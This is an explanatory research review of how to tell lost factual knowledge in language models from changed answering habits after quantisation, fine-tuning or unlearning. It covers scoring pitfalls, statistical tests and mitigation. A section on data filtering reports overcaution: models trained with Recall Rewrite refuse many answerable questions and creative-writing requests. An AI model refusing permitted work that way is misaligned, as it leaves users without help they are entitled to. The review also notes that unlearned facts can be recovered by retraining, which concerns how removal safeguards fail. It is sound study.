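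Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models before and after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation changes the weights without any training data, so the models can't have learned new facts or a new style from it. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights. Models that small often struggle with a test's required format, so the effects may be weaker in larger ones.

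### Exact matching and longer answers

In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference answer is "8 September 2010", and the model replies in a full sentence that a video game came out on "September 8, 2010". An exact-match program rejects this correct answer. According to the same paper, matching often rejects answers that people accept but rarely accepts ones that people reject. Based on a check by hand, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that exact matching severely underestimates accuracy, mostly because of differences in wording.

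The gap between the share of answers that match the reference exactly and the share that are correct can be large. In *Less Is More* (2026), Qwen 72B wrote queries for searching program code; 26.7% matched the reference exactly, but 43.3% returned the right result. The gap should be smaller for short factual answers, such as the name of a town, because there are fewer ways to write them. Most of the non-matching answers that Gekhman and colleagues checked in their experiment were indeed wrong.

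Fine-tuning on chatty replies can lower an exact-match score because the extra words prevent a match, and fine-tuning on bare names can raise it. A program that accepts any reply containing the right answer instead favors longer replies, which have more chances to include it. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) describes models that list several answers in a row to cover the correct one, and such a program might mark the list correct. The paper also found that models' wordy and concise replies differed significantly in performance. Longer answers may therefore be a sign that the model is less sure, and not just a change of style.

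### Option probabilities and written answers

Multiple-choice tests avoid the wording problem, but researchers can score them in several ways. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two common ones. The first shows the model only the question and measures the probability of each option's full text. The second labels the options with letters in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters.

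When a test scores the full text of each answer option, an option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short options, so some researchers divide by the number of tokens. Suppose a two-token option has a probability of 0.5 per token, and a six-token option has 0.7 per token. The short option has the higher total probability (0.25 against 0.12), but the long option scores higher after dividing by the number of tokens.

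Whether a weight change appears to help or harm can depend on these choices. The table shows how 4-bit quantisation changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions, each with one correct and one false answer.

| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full text, average per token | +9.8 points |
| Full text, total | +0.8 points |
| Letters, correct answer always first | −13.6 points |
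| Letters, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

All the changes except the second are statistically significant. This is not an isolated case. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with full text and those measured with letters had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas random noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77.

Scoring a model by the probability of each answer letter can give a different result from scoring what it writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter at the start of a reply with the option the model chose in its written answer. The two can differ because a chat model may begin with a word like "Sure", or refuse to answer. For Llama 2 7B, they differed on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the model scored 34.9% by letter probability but 41.0% by written answer. For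 Mixtral, a larger model, they differed on only 9.0% of questions, and the scores were 0.4 points apart. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored higher. If fine-tuning makes a model more conversational, scoring it by letter probability could make it seem to have forgotten facts it still states correctly.

Fine-tuning on short answers can make a model's written answers look worse than the probabilities it assigns to answer options. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 questions and answers about recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. MMLU accuracy, measured by the probabilities of the options, fell by an average of 0.4 points, while accuracy on four tests that require written replies fell by an average of 35 points. The models had begun to imitate their short training answers, and the median reply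 on a test of following instructions shrank from 190 words to 20.

Much of that loss came from changes in answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. Not all of the loss came from format, though. A model that stops writing out its working may make real errors on maths problems even if it has forgotten nothing. None of the four written tests mainly measures recall of facts. *SelfAug* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning badly damaged instruction-following but hardly changed scores on knowledge tests.

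Unlearning can produce the same gap between multiple-choice and written scores. Before NPO, the unlearning method that makes old answers less likely, Gu and colleagues' Zephyr model scored 58.5% on MMLU and gave 1,591 correct written answers to general-knowledge questions. Afterwards it scored 43.7% on MMLU, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but gave only 53 correct written answers. Judged by the written test alone, the model would seem to have lost almost all its general knowledge. Three other gradient-ascent models also finished with exactly 53 correct answers, and none of the four followed instructions in a separate test. Those 53 may be questions that the scoring marks correct whatever the model writes.

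### A preference for one position

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question, or can't use the lettered format, may select an option by its position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. It scored 47.6% with full-text scoring, which doesn't depend on answer order.

Weight changes can alter how often a model picks the first option. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit quantisation made five of the eight models choose it more often and three less often. The released version of TruthfulQA's MC1 task always lists the correct answer first, so a model that becomes more likely to pick the first option would appear more truthful unless the researcher shuffles the options. Changes on MC1 were significant in 10 of 32 tests with lettered scoring and in none of 48 with full-text scoring.

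The prompt can also create a preference for one letter. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B gave C the highest probability on about 85% of opinion questions. With a different instruction and no sample question, it did so on 32%.

Gu and colleagues used a control to detect this problem in unlearned models. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material. Some models chose it often, which looked like an admission of ignorance. The researchers then replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", and left it at E. They also tested each version of the option in random positions among the five.

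| Method | "I don't know" at E | Irrelevant sentence at E | "I don't know", shuffled | Irrelevant sentence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.1% | 2.4% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| GradDiff | 0.9% | 0.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| IDK+AP | 9.8% | 1.9% | 22.4% | 19.6% |

The NPO model chose option E just as often when that option was about the weather, so it wasn't admitting ignorance. The shuffled results fit a preference for position alone. Suppose a model picks the five positions with probabilities q₁ to q₅, whatever they contain. An option that is equally likely to be in any position is then chosen with probability (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅)/5 = 20%, whether the model favours E or, like GradDiff, avoids it.

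The original model responded to the meaning of "I don't know", since it chose that option more often than the irrelevant sentence in both tests. The model trained to refuse with IDK+AP is harder to interpret because it responded to the meaning when the option stayed at E but barely did after shuffling. Gu and colleagues do not name the model they used for the shuffled test, so the two halves of the table may describe different models.

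### A preference for "yes" or "no"

Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In BoolQ, a set of such questions, "yes" is correct for 62% of them. Quantisation to 4 bits reduced SmolLM2-135M's share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%. The model's probabilities barely separated true from false even before quantisation (an AUC of 0.517, where 0.5 is guessing), so it had little knowledge to lose.

If the model's answers were unrelated to the truth, its expected accuracy would be 0.58 × 0.62 + 0.42 × 0.38, or about 52%, before quantisation and 0.19 × 0.62 + 0.81 × 0.38, or about 43%, afterwards. The shift towards "no" would therefore lower accuracy by about 9 points, which would look like a loss of knowledge. On a set of questions where "no" was usually correct, the same shift would look like a gain.

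Fine-tuning can produce equally large swings by accident. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tested them on logic questions whose answers were true, false or unknown. Changing the random seed, which affects only the adapter's starting point and the data order, cut one model's accuracy on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true". Its accuracy on the other two kinds did not change.

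### Refusals and unreadable replies

A test that gives no credit for abstaining counts a refusal as an error. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios", so it scored zero on that subject when Wang and colleagues marked its written answers. The probabilities it assigned to the answer letters still yielded an answer to each question, so its written score was the lower of the two on this subject, unlike on MMLU as a whole.

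Unlearning often makes refusals more common. Ye and colleagues found that their refusal-trained models lost accuracy on the retain set mainly on direct questions, which they attribute to refusals spreading to harmless questions. The retain set also includes fill-in-the-blank sentences, which give the models less reason to refuse. So the models probably still contained many of the facts they seemed to have lost.

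The opposite mistake is to miss a refusal and count it as an answer, usually a false one. Abbas and colleagues initially detected refusals to harmful requests by looking for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. The method missed refusals from one family of models because they contained a curly apostrophe and the phrase list used a straight one. It also missed refusals that came after a long introduction. On 90 human-labelled replies, deliberately chosen to include many difficult ones, it found only a third of the refusals. A corrected version found 80%.

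Even the corrected version exaggerated the effect of quantisation. It recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals, whereas an estimate based on the human labels gave 3.6 points. Most of the 1.1-point difference came from refusals that the quantised models worded in ways the program didn't recognise. A similar error in a factual test would count abstentions as false answers.

Programs can also misread replies that do contain an answer. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of identifying which option a model had chosen in free-text replies to opinion questions. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a language model they fine-tuned for the task.

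### Judge models and chat templates

A judge model can recognize a date written in a different format, but the style of a reply can still affect its verdict. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found that GPT-3.5's verdicts as a judge were sensitive to the prompt and to extra context in the answers. In the warmth experiments, longer replies had slightly lower error rates, which could matter if fine-tuning doubles the length of a model's replies.

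Answer length can also mislead researchers who test methods for detecting hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that scoring answers by word overlap makes these methods look better than they are, and that answer length alone can detect hallucinations as well as complex methods. Changes in hedging can shift the hallucination rate on benchmarks such as *HalluScore*, where whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination depends on whether it expresses doubt.

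The last source of trouble is the chat template, a set of markers that show a chat model where each message begins and ends. Some templates also have separate channels for the model's reasoning and its final answer. If a researcher omits the template or uses one from another model, the input no longer resembles the model's post-training data. The model may then continue the question instead of answering it, or put the answer outside the text that the scoring program checks.

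Fine-tuning can lead to misplaced or incomplete answers even when the researcher uses the right template. After supervised fine-tuning by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 3.5% of answers ended up in the reasoning channel and about a quarter of replies lacked the final line the prompt required. Further training by reward cut these shares to 0% and 2.5%. Their tests cover reasoning and language in Greek, so they don't show how much a wrong template would lower scores on plain factual questions.

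### Two odd results on HaluEval

Format effects may explain two strange results in Ye and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods. Training Llama to prefer refusing questions about a celebrity (DPO-Rej) raised its HaluEval score from 70.8% to 91.8%, which would suggest that it had become better at avoiding hallucinations in general. Counterfactual tuning lowered four scores to below 50%, which is worse than chance.

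The meaning of these scores depends on which part of HaluEval Ye and colleagues used. In the question-answering part, half of the answers are false on average. Their appendix instead describes the general part, which consists of ordinary user requests with replies by ChatGPT. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had people label these replies, and 977 of the 5,000 contained a hallucination. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether a reply contained one would score 80.5%, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 19.5%. If a model answers "yes" with probability y regardless of the truth, then

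expected score = 80.5% − 61% × y

Several early models scored close to these two extremes. Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon got between 19.0% and 20.5%, and two of OpenAI's models got 80.4%. Alpaca got 9.5%, less than a model would get by always answering "yes", probably because many of its replies contained no clear answer and were counted as wrong.

A tendency to answer "yes" or a number of unreadable replies could each produce the low scores after counterfactual tuning. The third column below gives the share of "yes" answers that would produce each score if the model's answers did not depend on the truth. The last column gives the share of unreadable replies that would produce the same score if the model otherwise performed as well as it did before tuning.

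| Model and method | Score | "Yes" answers needed | Unreadable replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CFT | 38.2% | 69% | 46% |
| Llama, DPO-CF | 44.9% | 58% | 37% |
| Llama, AltPO | 45.4% | 58% | 36% |
| Mistral, DPO-CF | 33.5% | 77% | 59% |

Neither explanation involves the model making anything up. A model that leans towards "yes" calls too many true replies false. But Ye and colleagues do not publish the prompt or their rule for handling unreadable replies, so they may instead have graded replies the models wrote themselves. In that case, 50% would have no special meaning, and the low scores would be direct evidence of fabrication. That setup seems less likely, because the human labels they mention apply only to ChatGPT's replies.

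The improvement after refusal training is harder to explain. Answering "no" every time would raise Llama's score to 80.5% at most, so it can't account for 91.8%. A real improvement isn't plausible either, because in Li and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT scored between 79% and 87% on the general part without help and 91% when it received relevant facts.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the scoring gives credit for refusals. If every refusal counted as "not a hallucination" and Llama otherwise performed as before, it would have to refuse 72% of the items to reach 91.8%, which is a lot for a model that still answered 69% of the retain questions correctly. Mistral's score fell after both kinds of refusal training, although such a rule should have raised it unless Mistral seldom refused on this test.

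## How can lost knowledge be told from a changed way of answering?

No single test separates lost knowledge from a changed way of answering, but a researcher can rule out the other reasons for a lower score one at a time and treat the remaining drop as the best estimate of factual forgetting. Even then, the model may contain facts that it no longer gives, and finding them takes further tests.

### The procedure

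The researcher needs the versions of the model from before and after the weight change, and has to question both and score their answers in the same way.

1. Before testing the changed model, fix a set of questions that the original model reliably gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Kaplan and colleagues asked each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen example questions in each prompt. Repeated asking rules out lucky guesses.

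2. Mark every reply by its meaning as correct, false or abstained. This rules out a drop that comes only from wording. A grading model can do the marking. When Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the two agreed on 98.2% of labels. Their graders put abstentions in an "other" category that didn't count towards the score. That works for comparing what models can recall, but it would hide the effect of fine-tuning that makes a model refuse more often.

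3. Ask about each fact in several forms. This rules out a loss that affects only one kind of question. Rewording may not be enough, since it made no significant difference to the unmodified models that Calderon and colleagues tested. Direction did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed it. At least one version should also be worded unlike the training data, because Dang and colleagues found the most damage on questions that resembled it.

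4. Restore the old format. Put a few questions with answers in the prompt, or briefly train a copy of the model on known facts that are not in the test. This rules out cases where the model has the answer but no longer presents it as the test requires. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, describe a programming model that may answer a question about a US president and then carry on into code, which makes its answer hard to extract. Example questions in the prompt reduced the problem.

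5. Train a control model in the same format and for just as long, but without the suspect content. Kaplan and colleagues' control learned only known facts, and the warmth study's learned cold replies. This rules out harm that any further training would have done.

6. Compare the two models question by question instead of comparing totals. This shows how many answers changed in each direction, and whether chance could explain the difference.

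### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, and a program that accepts only exact matches marks 700 answers correct before and 600 after. The model seems to have lost a seventh of what it knew.

When the answers are marked by meaning, 60 more count as correct. The marking program had rejected them because the fine-tuned model now writes in full sentences. With example questions added to the prompt, the model answers another 15 correctly.

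| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Marked by meaning | 700 | 660 | 40 |
| Marked by meaning, with example questions | 700 | 675 | 25 |

The original model's replies already had the expected form, so its score stays at 700. If its score had gone up too, the researcher would have to measure the loss from the higher score.

Three quarters of the apparent loss has disappeared. The remaining loss of 25 answers is the difference between the 45 that became wrong and the 20 that became right.

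| | Fine-tuned model correct | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model correct | 655 | 45 |
| Original model wrong | 20 | 280 |

To check whether chance could produce this result, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two models differ. If b answers turned wrong and c turned right, then

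McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 20)² / (45 + 20) = 625/65 = 9.6

If answers were equally likely to change in either direction, a value at least this large would occur with probability about 0.002. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version that tests only for a decline. Its p-value is the probability of getting 45 or more heads in 65 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.0013.

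Both models answered the same questions, so a hard set lowers both scores together. Counting only the changed answers accounts for this and gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the 2.5-point drop. A researcher who treated the two scores as separate samples would get a standard error of 2.1 points and would probably dismiss the drop as noise (p about 0.23).

The test has to cover all 1,000 questions. If it covered only the 700 that the original model got right, answers could only change from right to wrong, so even random changes would look like a significant loss.

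McNemar's test shows that these two models differ, but it would take several training runs to establish that the same training always does this much damage. The test also can't identify the cause. If the control model had a net loss of 5 answers, the suspect content would account for about 20 of the 25. If some of the 45 lost answers had become abstentions, the researcher could repeat the test with "false" and "not false" in place of "wrong" and "correct" to see whether the rate of false answers had risen.

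### Equal accuracy can hide many changed answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after quantisation. Accuracy on seven tests differed by 2 points or less, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On TriviaQA, 2–4% of answers changed in this way.

Gains can balance losses even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small, so one form of 4-bit quantisation changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes also has roughly a one in three chance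 of becoming right. Free-form questions have far more possible wrong answers, so gains are less likely to cancel out losses there.

Harmon and colleagues counted the answers that changed in almost 30 comparisons of models before and after further training. They argue that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused low to moderate losses, with the highest in culture and general knowledge. The gains were largest in mathematics. A single average across subjects would have hidden much of this, because gains would have offset losses.

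Some of these changes come from guessing. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that turn wrong by chance as

chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong, about 8% would remain after subtracting it. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula. The correction assumes that the model guesses independently each time. A slightly changed model may well repeat its old guess, and then the correction subtracts too much.

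A model's answers can also change when its weights do not. Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together, so a model can give different replies even when its settings should make it repeatable. They cite work on reasoning models in which such effects changed accuracy by up to 9%. Running the original model twice shows how large the effect is. If its two runs in the example disagreed on 40 questions, 20 in each direction, noise could explain all 20 gains and 20 of the 45 losses, but not the net loss of 25.

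### Loss from the start or from the peak

The size of a loss also depends on the baseline, because a model can get better at answering before it loses any facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with the Alpaca instruction dataset, the model got 82.0% of the held-out factual questions right before fine-tuning, reached a high of 86.9% during training, and finished at 79.5%. The loss was therefore 7.4 points from the peak but only 2.6 from the start.

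Palit and colleagues saw a similar early rise in OLMo 2 1B, whose recall of old facts improved slightly although the training data repeated none of them. They attribute the improvement to the model learning to continue a prompt with an answer instead of other text. Its replies then began to include facts that it had already ranked first among the possible answers.

The loss from the start is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release the new model. But it understates the damage to stored facts if better formatting has made up for some of that damage. The loss from the peak allows for this, but it is probably a little too large, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. In the Alpaca experiment, the peak was the highest across several training runs.

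A control model gives a better baseline because it learns the format without the new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the small Qwen model finished 18 points below its control and 15 points below its own peak. Another option, which takes less compute, is to give the original model example questions so that it can follow the format from the start.

### Retraining on other facts

If the procedure confirms that a model has lost answers, the facts behind them may have been erased, or they may still be in the model but unreachable. The user gets a false answer in both cases, but a developer may be able to recover unreachable facts with a little training, whereas erased facts have to be taught again. In unlearning, where the goal is to remove facts, unreachable facts are a concern because they might come back.

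Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, each with a birthday, an employer and four other attributes. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people and then on questions about them, until it answered nearly all the questions correctly. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 updates.

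Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in the training on new people, trained each on half of the old questions for one epoch, and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 updates got nearly 100% right. The copy taken at the end of the training still got 96% right, compared with about 20% without the extra epoch. The two halves had no questions in common, so retraining on one could hardly have taught the model the answers to the other. They call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the facts but loses the ability to apply them to the task.

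The result is more convincing because the recovered figures were scored on exact matches, while the low ones were scored only on the first token of the answer. The test can't show whether the model lost the remaining 4% or only needed more retraining to recall it. A model trained on a single type of invented biography may also be easier to restore than one trained on ordinary text.

Whether a loss is reversible may depend on how long the training lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial language with several ways of writing each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those forms. The models soon stopped writing the omitted forms but could still interpret them for much longer, often for orders of magnitude more updates. Halving the learning rate doubled the time until a model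 stopped writing the forms, but quadrupled the time until its internal representations of them broke down. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language showed a similar delay. The study concerns grammar, not facts, but it suggests testing for recovery at several points in training.

### Bringing back unlearned facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used retraining to check whether unlearning removes facts. They divided the facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing one group would be little help with another. They made Llama 3 8B forget all five, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

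recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from pre-training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Even training on false statements had therefore left most of the true facts in the weights. The rate is somewhat inflated because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 83%.

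Results differed for birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and so easier to remove. If so, unlearning tests that first teach a model invented facts may make a method look more thorough than it would be on facts from pre-training.

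These birthdays were also used to check whether the retraining had taught the model the facts again. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so learning some of the birthdays helped little with the others. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) offer weaker evidence on this point in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, because they retrained the model on the forget set itself and may have taught it some of the material again. In one of their tests, unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 66–71%, depending on the learning rate, and a single round of retraining restored it to about 77%.

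Facts may still be in the weights even if retraining fails to bring them back. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The choice of retraining data also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that retraining on text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten material brought it back more reliably than retraining on text about the same topic.

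Failing to recover an answer through prompting is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is lost. Xu and colleagues found that five examples from the forget set, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning, did not restore models whose performance had collapsed, even when retraining did. A researcher who tries only prompting could therefore conclude that a fact was erased when retraining would recover it.

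### Looking for facts without retraining

Palit and colleagues restored old facts by editing the weights of a fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B. In each table of weights, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change from fine-tuning and removed it. Most of the old facts returned, including many that had stayed lost throughout training on real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

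The edit involves no training, so it can't have taught the model anything. It also lowered recall of the new facts, so it may simply have undone some of the fine-tuning. But once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones. Facts still missing after the edit may have been erased, or smaller parts of the weight change may be hiding them.

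Another approach is to look for signs of the right answer inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each question and paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge for a question is

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

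In one study, researchers scored answers in two ways: from the model's outputs, such as the probability of each answer, and with a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal representations. The classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average than the output-based scores, with a range of 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. On 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier scored it above every wrong answer.

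A researcher could use Gekhman and colleagues' measure before and after fine-tuning, though they did not test what happens when the weights change. If the model's outputs got worse while the classifier did as well as before, the facts would probably still be in the model. A drop in the classifier's performance would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can shift the representations, so the researcher would have to train a new classifier for the changed model. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers have failed to find knowledge in RMU models that carefully written prompts could still extract. Even a successful classifier shows only that the model's representations help to recognise a supplied answer, not that the model could produce it.

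Letting a model reason before it answers can help show whether it still stores a fact, and requires no access to the weights. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It also produced correct answers for 5–20% of the facts that the models did not seem to have stored, perhaps because they inferred some of these from other knowledge. A correct answer that appears only after reasoning is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model had stored the fact.

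Researchers have to run the same test on the original model, because recall can be poor before any weight change, especially for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

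## What keeps the error rate from rising?

Developers can limit the rise in false answers by changing the training data, restricting which weights training can alter, or penalising changes in the model's outputs. The best choice depends on whether the model has to learn a task, learn new facts or forget old ones.

### Stopping early, filtering and relabelling

A developer who only wants a new format or tone doesn't need the model to learn the facts in the training data, so the simplest remedy is to stop training before it does. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, stopping after 5 to 10 epochs avoided most of the damage, because the model had learned few of the new facts by then. Early stopping requires only a set of development questions, but it works less well when the training covers many tasks whose performance peaks at different times.

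Removing the unknown facts from the training data makes longer training safe. Without them, accuracy barely fell even after 50 epochs. But finding these facts takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers to sort their dataset, and their method would need adapting for long answers.

With a training set in which half the facts were new, they also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the true answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Part of that improvement comes from skipping hard questions, so it is fairer to compare shares of all test questions. By that measure, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

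| Answers to unknown training questions | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling avoided about five false answers for every correct one it lost. With relabelling, longer training also no longer made the model's answers less accurate, although the model gave slightly fewer of them.

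### Training on long answers the model could have written

A long answer can mix facts that are familiar and unfamiliar to the model, so deleting whole examples would waste much of the data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of restricting such answers to the familiar facts. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts from OASST1, a public set of conversations written by volunteers.

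FLAME replaces the human answer to a factual prompt with one generated by the base model. UNIT-cut keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

Recall Rewrite tests the base model on each factual claim in the human answer. Another model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the claims passed.

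Becker and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and checked each claim automatically. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: unsupported | Biographies: refusals | Other subjects: supported claims | Other subjects: unsupported | Other subjects: refusals |
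|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 2 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | about 2,900 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 | 7,842 | about 1,900 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 55 |

Recall Rewrite removed over three quarters of the unsupported claims from the biographies, but also half of the supported ones, mostly because it made the model refuse to answer. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it may suit a general assistant better. FLAME didn't help, probably because a base model's own answers already contain false claims.

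This caution can be excessive. In one test, half the questions contained a made-up concept. The Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of those, compared with 51% for the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. In a test of following instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

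To check the cause, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals the same. When the model was trained on only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported and it refused 214 times. With an even mix of known and unknown claims, 39.5% were supported and it refused 13 times. With only unknown claims, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4 times. A developer may therefore have to remove nearly all the unknown claims to get much benefit. However, the three training sets differed in the number of claims per answer, and the test used only one model. Recall Rewrite did raise the share of supported claims in a second model, OLMo 3 7B, from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies.

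### Training only the attention weights

Freezing some weights can stop a model from learning new facts without anyone sorting the data. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights of Qwen 2.5-1.5B on their mixture of known and unknown facts. The model still learned the question format and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. It learned only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% when they trained all the weights.

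Attention weights don't seem to be special in this respect. Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of the feed-forward layers. When they trained one part, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 91.8%. When they trained another, it learned 24.2% and its accuracy was 88.3%. The model lost more old facts when it learned more new ones, so freezing helps to the extent that it prevents learning.

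It is unclear whether the same method works in larger models. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so they had to train only one of the attention tables. But the figures they refer to show no such problem and match those for the small model. Filtering the data so that the small model trained only on known facts protected it slightly better than freezing, with held-out accuracy of 95.8%. Freezing is mainly useful when sorting the data would take too many resources.

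### Self-distillation

These methods all work by keeping new facts out, so a company can't use them to teach its chatbot about this year's products. Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while limiting how much its other answers change.

Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of it, called the teacher, and continued training the original, called the student, on known and new facts together. The student minimises

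total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average over answer tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over tokens y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

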